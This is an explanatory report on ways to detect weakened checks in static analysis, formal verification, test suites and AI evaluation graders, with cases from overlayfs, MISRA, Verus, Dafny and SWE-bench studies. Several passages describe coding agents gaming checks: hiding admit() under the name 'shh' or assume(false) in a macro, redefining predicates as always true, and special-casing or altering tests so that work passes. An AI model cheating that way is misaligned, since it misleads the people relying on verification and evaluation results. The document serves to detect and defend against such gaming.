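A weakened check passes just as a sound one does, so its results do not reveal the change. Detecting the change requires a point of comparison, such as an earlier version of the check, a claim known to be false, a faulty program or a separate reading of the task. The easiest methods use only the files that define the check, while the most laborious require either people to review cases or secret tests prepared in advance.

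### Comparing two versions of a check

For suppressions, comparing versions means following each one through the project's history. Line numbers alone are not enough, because a comment moves whenever someone adds code above it. Hu and colleagues built the histories behind their counts as follows:

1. For each commit, find the suppressions that the previous version contained and this one does not. Record them as deleted.
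2. List the suppressions in the newest version. Record them as still present.
3. For each suppression on either list, look up the history of its line in the version control system. The oldest entry shows when a developer added it.

A developer can run the tool with suppressions turned off, match each suppression to the warnings it would hide, and delete any suppression that matches no warnings.

This procedure covers comments in the code but not configuration files. It could also have missed the overlayfs bug. If the compiler would have warned about `error` both before and after the 2016 change, the suppression hid one warning in each version, and only the meaning of the warning changed. A stricter rule would require a new review of a suppression whenever someone edits the function it covers. Under that rule, the overlayfs suppression would have been due for review in 2016.

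Specifications can also be compared automatically. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes a tool that parses a Verus program before and after a language model edits it. For each function, the tool hashes the specification into a short code that changes when the specification does. It rejects the new program if any hash differs or a function is missing. It also looks for new uses of `assume`, `external_body` and other markers that make Verus accept something without proof.

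A specification's meaning can change while its text stays the same. For example, one function in a verified storage system must leave a list `valid`, and `valid` is defined separately as sorted and without duplicates. If an agent redefined `valid` as "always true", the function's specification would look unchanged. Lynette, the comparison tool that Strelbytska and colleagues use, therefore requires such definitions and the executable code to stay identical. An agent may add definitions and lemmas but may not delete anything.

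Lynette ignores the inside of proofs so that an agent can prove a lemma in any way. This would let through a proof that consists only of `admit()`, which makes Verus accept the current goal. Strelbytska and colleagues added a second test that rejects any such marker that was not in the original task. Their examples of cheating include importing `admit` under the name `shh` and hiding `assume(false)` inside a macro, both of which a reviewer who reads only the proof could miss.

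A structural comparison shows that a check has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. For example, it would flag a harmless rewrite of `x > 0` as `0 < x`. It works best when nobody has a reason to change the specification, such as when an agent only has to supply a proof. It also can't detect a specification that was too weak from the start.

### Asking the verifier to prove something false

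A verifier can prove anything, including false statements, if its assumptions contradict each other. A vacuity test checks for such contradictions. The developer adds `assert false` after the other assertions and runs the verifier again. The verifier should report a failure, because "false" is never true. If it proves the assertion instead, no execution reaches that point, and the original pass was vacuous.

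Certora's *Checking Specifications* gives an example from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A function called `balanceOf` returns the number of tokens in an account, but it stops with an error if the account's address is zero. The rule for the verifier, slightly simplified, is:

```
require balanceOf(0, token) == 0
require balanceOf(user, token) <= supply(token)
assert  balanceOf(user, token) > 0 => exists(token)
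```

Here `require` works like `assume`, and `=>` means "implies". The rule is meant to check that every token a user holds exists. Its author probably wrote the first line to say that address zero holds no tokens. But calling `balanceOf` with address zero always causes an error, and the verifier ignores executions that end in an error. No execution gets past the first line, so the rule would pass even if users could hold tokens that do not exist. Adding `assert false` at the end exposes the mistake, because the rule still passes. Deleting the first line fixes it.

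Certora also offers a test for assertions that are true whatever the program does. In one example, a rule about transfers should compare the receiver's balance before and after. It records the earlier balance but then compares the later balance with itself. The tool finds this by removing the preconditions and operations and checking whether the assertion still holds.

Passing a vacuity test shows only that at least one execution reaches the end, and Certora warns that the test is not a good measure of coverage. In the double-free example, the precondition `cmd != READ` hid a bug in one branch. Other commands still reach the end of the procedure, so an `assert false` there fails and the procedure passes the test. To find the unreachable branch, the developer has to put an `assert false` inside each branch. Even that would not reveal the problem in the array search that assumed its index was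 always in range, because every line was reachable.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, use the same test on Dafny specifications and point out that it can miss a contradiction. If the prover stops before finding it, `assert false` remains unproved and the specification looks sound.

A requirement can also be vacuous when the assumptions are consistent. Strelbytska and colleagues describe a specification of a protocol for electing a leader from a group of machines. The property to prove was that no two machines are leaders in the same term. Because of a mistake, a machine could stand for election only if one variable had two different values at once. In a group of two or more machines, none could ever become a candidate, so there were never two leaders. The system could still remain in its starting state forever, so an `assert false` would presumably have failed as it should,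 without revealing the mistake. A better test is to check whether the relevant event, here a machine becoming leader, can happen at all. The same specification also included the property that a leader eventually emerges, which was false for any group of three or more.

A similar trick works for ordinary tests. A developer can add an assertion that always fails at the end of a test, then run the whole suite. If the suite still passes, either the test never reached the assertion or the harness hid the failure. This would catch tests that exit early with "success" and build scripts that ignore failures because of `|| true`.

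### Planting faults in the program

A check that examines real cases may still accept wrong answers. Mutation testing measures this by putting small deliberate faults into a program and seeing whether the check fails. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, gives the example of changing `<` to `>`. Each altered program is called a mutant. Barnes considers the method especially important when one AI agent writes both the code and the tests and also judges the results.

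Suppose a shop's program subtracts a discount of 5.00 from a price of 24.99, and a test requires the total to be 19.99. A mutant that adds the discount instead gives 29.99 and fails the test. If a developer has rewritten the test to accept any positive number, the mutant passes. Running both versions of a test suite on the same mutants shows which faults the new version no longer catches. Comparing the lists of caught mutants is more useful than comparing the totals, because even if each version catches 80 mutants out of 100, the new one may miss ten that the old one caught.

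Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test should fail on them. For example, a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one while `i < n` does the same thing with `i != n`, as long as n is not negative. Someone has to recognise these equivalent mutants, or the suite will look weaker than it is.

To detect a weakened check on a verified program, researchers can test whether a mutant, a deliberately altered version of the program, still verifies. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system that carried out each request exactly once, although its specification did not require this. When the researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the faulty system still passed verification. Silva and colleagues also report that IronSpec (2024), a tool for testing specifications, found ten specification bugs in six verified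 Dafny systems. Each bug could let an incorrect implementation pass.

Developers can also mutate the specification. For a sorting procedure that must return its items in ascending order, a developer could add the requirement that no items disappear. If the procedure still verifies, the original specification was weaker than it needed to be. Someone must then decide whether the procedure was meant to meet the extra requirement.

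The share of mutants that a verifier rejects only roughly measures a specification's strength. Equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code, make the share too low. It can also be too high, because a mutant whose output the specification allows may still fail to verify if the loop invariants written for the original code no longer fit.

### Certifying how much a specification allows

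Silva and colleagues replace this rough measure with evidence that anyone can check again. For each input x that meets the precondition, let A(x) be the set of outputs that satisfy the postcondition. They define four kinds of specification:

| Kind | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least one input meets the precondition, and A(x) contains exactly one output for every such input |
| Weak | A(x) contains more than one output for some input |
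| Vacuous | No input meets the precondition |
| Infeasible | A(x) is empty for some input |

To show that a specification is strong, the tool DafnyCert generates a harness that calls the method twice with the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove that the two outputs are equal. Dafny reasons about each call from the method's contract, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if the contract allows a single output for that input. DafnyCert then adds an `assert false` to the harness to test whether the proof is vacuous.

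The tool shows that a specification is weak by finding a mutant that also verifies and an input on which the mutant and the original give different outputs. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative. The tool replaced the whole method with one that always returns 0, and this still verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462. The benchmark this method came from had labelled the specification strong.

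DafnyCert settled 3,570 of 3,910 methods from two benchmarks automatically, and Silva and colleagues supplied the remaining 340 certificates separately. Overall, 3,323 specifications were weak. This total doesn't show how common weak specifications are in general, because one benchmark had asked a language model to write a weak specification for every problem. In that benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People had labelled the other benchmark by hand, and the certificates contradicted 20 of their 218 labels. In 19 of those cases, people had labelled a weak specification strong. Reading a specification is therefore an unreliable way to judge its strength.

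A specification can be weak without being faulty. For example, the specification of a method that finds a zero in an array may allow it to return any of several positions. The definition also excludes programs that use random numbers, since they can give different outputs for the same input.

A strong specification can still be wrong, because strength depends only on how many outputs it permits. For example, a specification could require the average order value to equal spending multiplied, rather than divided, by the number of orders. This allows exactly one output for every input, and a program with the same mistake would pass verification. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a strong specification may describe behaviour that nobody intended.

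Their test also ignores every input that the precondition excludes, so it can find a weakened postcondition but not an added assumption. For example, the earlier sorting specification can count as strong even if it covers only lists without duplicates.

One way to detect a weakened check is to keep a list of inputs that every specification must cover. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a benchmark where agents write specifications for given programs. The benchmark rejects any precondition that excludes a required input. For one program with a loop, GPT-5.6 Luna twice proved a claim that held only for inputs of zero or less. The proofs were valid, but the benchmark rejected both because the task also included positive inputs. The method protects only the inputs on the list, so in the double-free example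 it would have worked only if someone had included a READ command.

### Comparing the tests with the task description

A check can also be compared with what the task asks for. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, present a tool that does this before a coding agent starts work. It uses three AI agents:

1. One reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean.
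2. Another translates the tests into Lean without correcting or judging them.
3. The third connects the two, so that Lean can check whether the specification passes each test.

If the specification fails a test and the connection is complete, Lean produces a proof of the conflict. In one example, the task requires years to have four digits, so the specification gives "0001" for the year 1. Lean confirms that this conflicts with an altered test whose expected output is "001".

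Biyani and Dvijotham tested the tool on 349 SWE-bench tasks with altered tests, in the style of Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks. They also ran it on the original tasks to count false alarms. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge each task five times and took the majority verdict.

| Method and model | Conflicts found | With a Lean proof | Declared free of conflict | No verdict | False alarms on original tasks |
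|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Majority of five judgements, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

Simply asking the same model for a judgement found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. But SpecGuard wrongly cleared only 8.1% of the altered tasks, compared with 39.8% for the direct request, because it often gave no verdict instead. That helps only if somebody acts on the missing verdicts. Treating each one as a warning would catch about 92% of the altered tasks, but would also flag about 24% of the original ones.

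A Lean proof shows that the translated test and the specification disagree, but not that either translation is accurate. An expert examined 60 of the proofs and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. One proof was vacuous even though the conflict was real. It never used the test's expected result, so it would have succeeded whatever that result was.

In 51 of the 349 tasks, the description did not cover the behaviour that the altered test checked, so the right outcome was no verdict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard still produced proofs of conflict in 32% of runs on these tasks. These proofs counted as successes because the tests had been altered, but the agent may have inferred the intended behaviour from the code.

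Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects. SpecGuard found nine, wrongly cleared one and gave no verdict on the other 12. People had already reported all 22, and conflicts nobody has noticed may be harder to find.

SpecGuard can detect when a developer changes an expected value to match faulty code, because the new value contradicts the description. It will not detect when someone deletes a test or makes it more lenient. A program that meets the description still passes a more lenient test, so the two do not conflict. The method is more useful for deciding what to do about a failing test. If the test contradicts the description, changing it is probably a correction; otherwise, the fault is more likely to be in the code.

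### Running the old and new checks side by side

A more direct method is to run both versions of a check on the same system and list every case that failed before and passes now. The list covers all kinds of weakening, including changes to the harness or grader that a comparison of specifications would miss. It doesn't show which cases are real defects, so somebody has to review them.

If the list of removed alarms is long, checking a random sample can put an upper limit on the number of real defects in it. Logozzo and colleagues' method of comparing program versions removed 600 alarms from three projects. If a reviewer examined a random 60 of them and found no real defect, the 95% upper bound would still be about 4.9%, or roughly 30 real defects among the 600. This is because, if a share p of the alarms were real, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when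 p is about 4.9%. To bring the bound below 1%, the reviewer would have to examine about 235 alarms and find no real defect.

Whether 30 possible defects are acceptable depends on how much harm they could do. A team can sample separately from each kind of alarm, reviewing every excused security warning but only a few excused naming warnings. The sample within each group has to be random, because reviewers who choose cases that look easy to judge will tend to choose obvious false alarms.

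The calculation also assumes that the reviewers judge every case correctly. A reviewer who dismisses correct alarms, as some of Coverity's customers did, will find no defects in any sample. One precaution is to mix known defects into the sample without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers dismiss those too, their failure to find defects in the rest of the sample is weak evidence that it has none.

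If only the grader in an AI evaluation has changed, evaluators can score the same saved transcripts with both versions, so any difference in scores comes from the grader. A change to the harness can affect what the model does, so evaluators have to run the model again with both versions. Because results vary from run to run, they need to run each version several times, or they may mistake chance for an effect of the change.

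The comparison covers only the current version of the system. In 2015, a reviewer would rightly have called the excused overlayfs warning false, because the bug did not exist yet. A team therefore needs to keep the old check and rerun it on later versions, for example before each release, even if its failures no longer block the build.

### Held-out tests and planted failures

A held-out test can reveal that developers or agents have fitted a system to the tests they could see. If a program returns stored answers for the inputs in the visible tests, it will fail on other inputs. But held-out tests that use only different inputs can miss a special case. One of Zhong and colleagues' altered tests expected 3 instead of 2 for the range from 10 to 20. A program with a special case for that range would be correct everywhere else, so only a held-out test with the same range and the right answer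 would expose it.

Held-out tests usually share a harness and a grader with the visible ones. If a developer has changed the harness so that it ignores failures, the held-out tests will pass too. Developers who see the results can also fit the system to the held-out tests, so a team should use them rarely and replace them from time to time.

A team can test a check by planting failures, which means preparing cases that should fail and confirming that the check still fails them. Old bugs are a good source of these cases, since the team can restore a bug that the previous check caught and see whether the new check catches it.

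Zhai and colleagues tested an AI auditor on 12 pairs of programs, each with one sound version and one version with a planted defect. All 24 passed their proofs, so the verifier alone could not distinguish the sound versions from the defective ones. One defective program had an incorrect body, but an added rule let the proof skip the body and supply the expected result. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions.

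Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for each rate runs from 75.8% to 100%, so the auditor could miss nearly a quarter of such defects. A check would have to catch all 59 planted failures in a test of 59 to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. Even then, the result applies only to failures like the planted ones. Zhai and colleagues wrote their planted failures for the experiment, and an agent that is trying to pass may find methods that nobody planted.

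### Choosing methods for different checks

Comparing old and new results works well for static analysers, because each warning comes with a file, a line and a rule. A team can run the analyser with all suppressions and configuration changes turned off, list the warnings that reappear and review a sample. It can then track suppressions through commits and review again those whose surrounding code has changed. Planted bugs are most useful when a vendor changes or removes a rule, because there is no suppression to track.

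Mutation testing gives the most direct evidence of how much a change has weakened a test suite. It can be slow on a large project because the tests have to run again for each mutant, but a team can restrict the mutants to the code that the changed tests cover. Before running it, it's worth adding a deliberate failure to see whether the harness reports it. If a coding agent writes the program, held-out tests can catch special cases written just to pass the visible tests. Tests with random results need repeated runs on both correct and faulty code.

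Evaluators of AI models can test a grader by planting faulty answers and seeing whether it passes them, since they cannot easily plant a small, known fault in the model itself. In a safety evaluation, transcripts with known violations help estimate how many violations the grader misses. This estimate depends on the planted transcripts resembling the model's real output, so evaluators should also review a random sample of the transcripts that passed. When they change the grader, they can score the saved transcripts with both versions. They can also use held-out tasks to check whether developers have fitted the model to the public ones.

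## What should be recorded and reported when a check is changed?

Many of these methods depend on information that only the person who changes the check can supply. A reviewer who finds an old exception needs to know which alarms it was meant to cover and why they seemed false. An evaluator comparing two graders needs a saved copy of the old one. Within a project, this information belongs in a record kept with the exception, and when an organisation publishes an evaluation score, the information belongs next to the score.

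### Missing reasons

SpotBugs lets Java developers suppress a warning with an annotation that has an optional `justification` field. Tessl's *warning suppression* documents an older form of the annotation, in which the field defaults to an empty string. *public @interface SuppressFBWarnings* describes a different version that makes the field compulsory, so Java rejects an annotation without it but accepts any text there, even an empty string.

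If nobody writes down why a check was changed, later readers have to infer the reason from the code. Liargkovas and colleagues had to do this for much of their sample of suppressions. Two researchers categorized the suppressions independently and agreed on 91% of the annotations but only 84% of the entries in configuration files. Some of the disagreement was probably about the boundaries between categories. Still, if two people who study a suppression closely can disagree about its purpose, a developer in a hurry is unlikely to do better.

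### Deviation records in safety-critical code

MISRA, a collaboration between manufacturers, component suppliers and engineering consultancies, publishes rules for writing critical software in C and C++. MISRA (2020) sets out what a project must do before it can claim to comply with them. This guidance has been mandatory for the C rules since the second amendment to the 2012 edition.

A project may never break a Mandatory rule. It may break a Required rule only with an approved deviation, and the record of that deviation should include:

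- the rule and the circumstances in which breaking it is acceptable
- the reason, with enough background to explain the context and the language issues
- any risk assessment and precautions that developers must follow.

The team must also be able to find every place in the code where the deviation applies. The deviation needs the consent of a designated technical authority, who must refuse it if its purpose is "[s]imply to satisfy the convenience of the developer" or if a reasonable alternative way of writing the code would make it unnecessary.

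False alarms need a different record. The team has to explain why the tool's report is wrong and, if possible, get the tool's developer to agree. The developer's review would have helped when Coverity's customers confidently rejected correct reports, because the developer could have corrected the customers. The record also distinguishes false alarms from real violations that the team has decided to accept, which a bare suppression comment does not.

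### An approved exception with a mistake in it

MISRA includes a filled-in deviation record for vehicle software that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and stores the result in 32 bits. The rules require the code to convert the numbers to 32 bits before multiplying them. The project's compiler then uses a routine that can take 100 processor cycles instead of a one-cycle instruction. The delay breaks a timing limit and puts the vehicle's emissions target at risk, so the engineers leave out the conversions.

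They kept a thorough record, including why they rejected a faster clock, a new processor, another compiler and a rewritten library routine. They limited the suppression to one macro, a named piece of code that developers reuse, so the warning stays on everywhere else. A software team leader proposed the deviation, and an engineering director approved it a month later.

But the record's risk assessment is wrong to describe the two versions of the code as functionally identical and the deviation as having no consequences. When ordinary integers have 32 bits, C turns a 16-bit number that the programmer has not converted into a signed integer, which can be at most 2,147,483,647. Multiplying 50,000 by 50,000 gives 2,500,000,000, which exceeds that limit, and the C standard does not define what happens next. With the conversions, the calculation uses unsigned integers, and the product always fits.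 The processor may give the right answer anyway, and the real quantities may never be so large, but the record sets no limit on them.

The macro also accepts numbers of any size, although the deviation covers only 16-bit numbers. If a developer later passes it two 32-bit numbers and stores the result in 64 bits, the program can lose the upper half of the product. The macro would suppress the warning for this mistake, which the rule is meant to catch. The comment in the code also cites the deviation as R_00102, but the record's number is D_00102.

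A complete, signed record is therefore weak evidence that an exception is safe. It is useful mainly because later reviewers can check it. The error in this record is easy to find because the engineers wrote down their reasoning and the exact code, neither of which would have appeared in a suppression comment alone.

### A record for the overlayfs exception

MISRA's example has no expiry date. An exception can become harmful when the code around it changes, so a record should say when somebody must look at it again. For the overlayfs suppression of 2015, it might have read:

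| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | The compiler warns that `error` may have no value when the function returns |
| Scope | The variable `error` in `ovl_copy_xattr` |
| Reason | False alarm: the variable always has a value by then |
| Evidence | The function reaches the loop only if there is an attribute to copy, and every path through the loop sets `error` |
| Must stay true | Every pass through the loop sets `error` |
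| Could hide | A later change that lets the loop finish without setting `error` |
| Alternative | Set `error` to 0 at the start |
| Owner | The author of the patch |
| Approved by | A maintainer of overlayfs |
| Review | Whenever somebody edits the function |
| Expires | 12 months after the patch is merged |

Szeredi's change came ten months later and broke the condition in the "must stay true" row. The review rule would have applied immediately. If everyone had overlooked the rule, the exception would still have expired two months later, more than three years before the bug was fixed. An expiry date works only if something happens when it passes, such as the tool reporting the warning again.

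The "alternative" row might have prevented the exception. Under MISRA's rules, an approver would have had to ask why the author could not give the variable a starting value, as Shui did in 2020.

Expiry dates also create work, because they bring false alarms back. A team with 1,000 exceptions that each last a year would have to review about four every working day. It could let exceptions to naming rules last longer than exceptions that might hide a crash.

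### Recording what a checker assumed

Some exceptions go unrecorded because the tool itself makes them. Many program checkers ignore certain errors to avoid false alarms. A developer who sees no warnings cannot tell which errors the checker ruled out and which it never checked for, so testers have to test everything again. *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2012) proposed that a checker write its assumptions into the program where it makes them.

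They add a statement, `assumed P as a`, which records that the checker took condition P for granted and gives the assumption the name a. Unlike the `assume` statement described earlier, it does not block any executions. The name a works as a variable that starts out true and takes the value of P when the program reaches the statement. If the checker needs the assumption to prove an assertion Q, it marks Q as verified under a. A later tool then has to show only that

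a or Q

is true. In other words, it has to consider Q only in cases where the assumption fails. If the proof used several assumptions, all of them must hold to excuse Q, so the condition becomes "(a₁ and a₂ and a₃) or Q". If the checker proved Q without any assumptions, nothing remains to test.

Christakis and colleagues passed the remaining conditions to Pex, a test generator that runs a program, tracks the conditions that decide which branch it takes, and calculates inputs that would make it take a different one. Each condition added to the program creates a new branch, so Pex looks for inputs that break the assumption.

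In their main example, a function receives two objects, each holding a number that is not zero. If the numbers have the same sign, the function reverses the sign of the first. It then returns their product, which should always be negative. The function has two bugs:

- **Aliasing:** both arguments can refer to the same object. If that object holds 3, reversing the sign changes both numbers to −3, and the product is 9.
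- **Overflow:** the product may not fit in 32 bits. Multiplying 50,000 by −50,000 then gives 1,794,967,296, a positive number.

A Microsoft checker called Clousot reports neither bug, because it assumes that the arguments are different objects and that numbers never overflow. Christakis and colleagues compared the tools on this function and two others:

| Function | Checker alone | Pex alone | Pex with the recorded assumptions |
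|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two numbers | No bugs | Aliasing | Aliasing and overflow |
| Sum of squares | No bugs | Overflow before the loop | Overflow before and inside the loop |
| A student's rating of a teacher | No bugs | No bugs | Aliasing |

In the last example, the function fails when a teaching assistant is their own teacher. Nothing in the code led Pex to try such a case until the code included the assumption "the teacher is not the student".

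They also measured how much testing the approach saves. They wrote a list class of about 270 lines and allowed themselves two hours to verify it. They did not finish the proof for one method in that time, and they added assumptions of their own to two others. Pex had to test only those three methods and generated 66% fewer tests than for the whole class. When they used a version of the verifier that ignored overflow, a fourth method needed testing and the saving fell to 58%.

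These results show that the method works on small programs that its inventors chose or wrote. They modified the Dafny verifier to imitate the shortcuts of other checkers and left trials on large code bases for later. They did not measure whether the smaller test suite missed bugs that the larger one would have caught. The method covers only assumptions that a checker makes deliberately, so it does not protect against faults in the checker itself.

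Developers can also add `assumed` statements by hand. In the earlier example of average spending, `assumed orders ≠ 0 as a` would let the checker accept the division, and Pex would then look for a customer with no orders. If such customers cannot exist, Pex's failing test repeats the false alarm. The developer still has to find out whether such customers exist, but now has a concrete case to check.

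### What to publish with a changed score

A reader of an AI evaluation usually sees only the final score. To judge whether a change to the check has affected it, the reader needs to know:

- which versions of the tasks, harness and grader the evaluators used
- which results they excluded or relabelled, and who decided
- whether they made that decision before they saw the results
- what the score is under both the old rule and the new one
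- how many passes they reviewed, as well as how many failures.

The last item matters because reviewing only failures can move a score in only one direction. Reporting the score under each rule, as METR did with its three treatments of cheating, lets readers see how much the result depends on the rule.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) gives a good example of a public correction. The study ran four AI models 100 times each on the same security-testing task. An earlier draft had reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. When Erdem checked the complete logs, he found that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. The harness had recorded most server errors as refusals.

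The figures have different denominators:

| What Erdem counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Calls to the model that returned the error | 91 of 1,135 (8.0%) |
| Runs with at least one such error | 42 of 100 |
| Runs that the errors cut short | 39 of 100 |
| Runs in which the model itself refused | 0 of 100 |

The 42% in the draft matches the share of runs with at least one error. The share of calls that failed was much smaller, because most calls in an affected batch still succeeded.

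The evidence for the new label is strong. All 91 entries contained the same error text. The errors arrived after half a second on average, while real answers took between 2.2 and 5 seconds. In one run, the model carried out four steps under the same instructions before the error appeared on the fifth. Erdem also searched the rest of Claude's logs for phrases such as "I cannot", in case the harness had missed real refusals, and found none.

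Relabelling the errors could not restore the missing data. The harness stopped a run if it recorded a refusal after the first two steps, so server errors recorded as refusals ended 39 runs early. Erdem reports that Claude completed the whole task in 61 of 100 runs, which counts every interrupted run as a failure. Leaving those runs out would give 61 of 61, which could be too high because a run in which the model was struggling would probably have lasted longer and had more chance of meeting an error. Erdem plans to repeat the runs with a harness that retries after this error.

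Erdem discloses nearly everything on the list. The paper names the exact model versions, gives the old and new interpretations, and makes clear that the audit came after the results. Erdem also published the harness and all 400 logs, so anyone can repeat the count. The main weakness is that the study's only author both designed the harness and decided how to relabel its results.

### Deciding before the results are known

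Writing a rule down in advance prevents someone who already knows the results from choosing the rule that gives the score they prefer. With Erdem's data, a developer who wanted to show that a model was capable could leave out the interrupted runs and report 100%, while one who wanted to show that it was harmless could report 61%. Either choice can sound reasonable afterwards.

A rule written in advance can still miss a case. Erdem's harness already retried a call if the user had exceeded a usage limit, and it deleted and repeated any run in which every step had failed. Neither rule covered an overloaded server that failed in the middle of a run. A broader rule would have covered this case, such as "if the service returns an error instead of an answer, try again, and report how often this happened". For cases that no rule covers, the evaluators can ask someone to decide from the error message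 alone, without knowing which model produced it or how the decision would affect the score.

Under MISRA, a customer and a software supplier agree in their contract, at the start of a project, how strictly each rule will apply. They may make a rule stricter than MISRA does, but they may not downgrade a Required rule. They can also approve permits in advance, which describe common situations where breaking a particular rule is acceptable.

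MISRA describes two ways to run such a contract. The supplier can write its own deviations and have the customer review them at agreed points, which is flexible, but the customer may reject some after the code is finished. Alternatively, the customer can allow only deviations that fit a permit. This prevents most unreasonable exceptions but takes more preparation, and work may stop while the two sides discuss an unexpected case. Evaluators who fix their rules in advance face the same choice between flexibility and control.

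At the end of the project, the supplier must summarise its compliance with each rule, reporting the least strict treatment the rule received anywhere in the code. If the supplier enforced a rule in its own code but switched it off for code from elsewhere, the summary must list the rule as "disapplied". An evaluation report could do the same. If a developer reviewed flagged transcripts for one model but not for another, it should not describe the whole comparison as reviewed.

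### Empty reasons

One objection to these requirements is that people will write whatever gets the form accepted. A compulsory `justification` field can produce thousands of entries that read "false positive", which may be worse than blank ones because they make it look as if somebody checked. The mistake in MISRA's own example shows that even a careful author and a senior approver can get the important part wrong.

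Writing a record for every suppression can also take a long time. At ten minutes each, records for Salt's 3,200 suppressions would take more than 500 hours, and most would probably concern style. MISRA reduces this work by not requiring deviation records for its Advisory rules, although the team still has to identify the violations. It also lets one record cover many similar violations, as long as a list shows where they are. A team could similarly write one record for "tests may use internal attributes" and keep detailed records for exceptions that might hide a crash or a security fault.

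Asking for facts that somebody can check also helps. A reviewer can't easily dispute "false positive", but can test the claim that "every pass through the loop sets `error`", and test it again after each change. A tool can enforce some fields, such as the expiry date and the scope, without any judgement.

### Secret tests and outside reviewers

Publishing the details of a test can also spoil it, because developers may then fit their models to the tasks or the grader.

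Most of the items on the list reveal little about the tasks. An evaluator can report that it removed 12 of 500 tasks because their recorded answers were wrong, and give the scores before and after the removal, without publishing any of the tasks. It can also publish a hash of the task file before testing begins so that others can later confirm the file hasn't changed, though the hash doesn't show whether the tasks are good.

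Someone has to see the tasks and exclusions to judge whether they are sound, and an outside reviewer can do this under a confidentiality agreement. MISRA has a similar arrangement, in which the supplier must give the customer its deviation records and its plan for checking each rule. If the customer asks, the supplier must also provide the versions and settings of its tools and evidence that each tool detects the violations it should. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent evidence would be that the grader catches planted failures.

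A reviewer with private access may still depend on the developer. MISRA allows the customer and the supplier to be two departments of the same company. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it says this did not change its conclusions. A reviewer who sees only cases the developer selects can miss problems in the rest, just like someone who reads only the flagged transcripts. An outside reviewer therefore needs to choose a random sample of passes, run the old and new graders on the same transcripts, and be free to publish any disagreement with the developer. The report should also state whether the reviewer was able to do these things.
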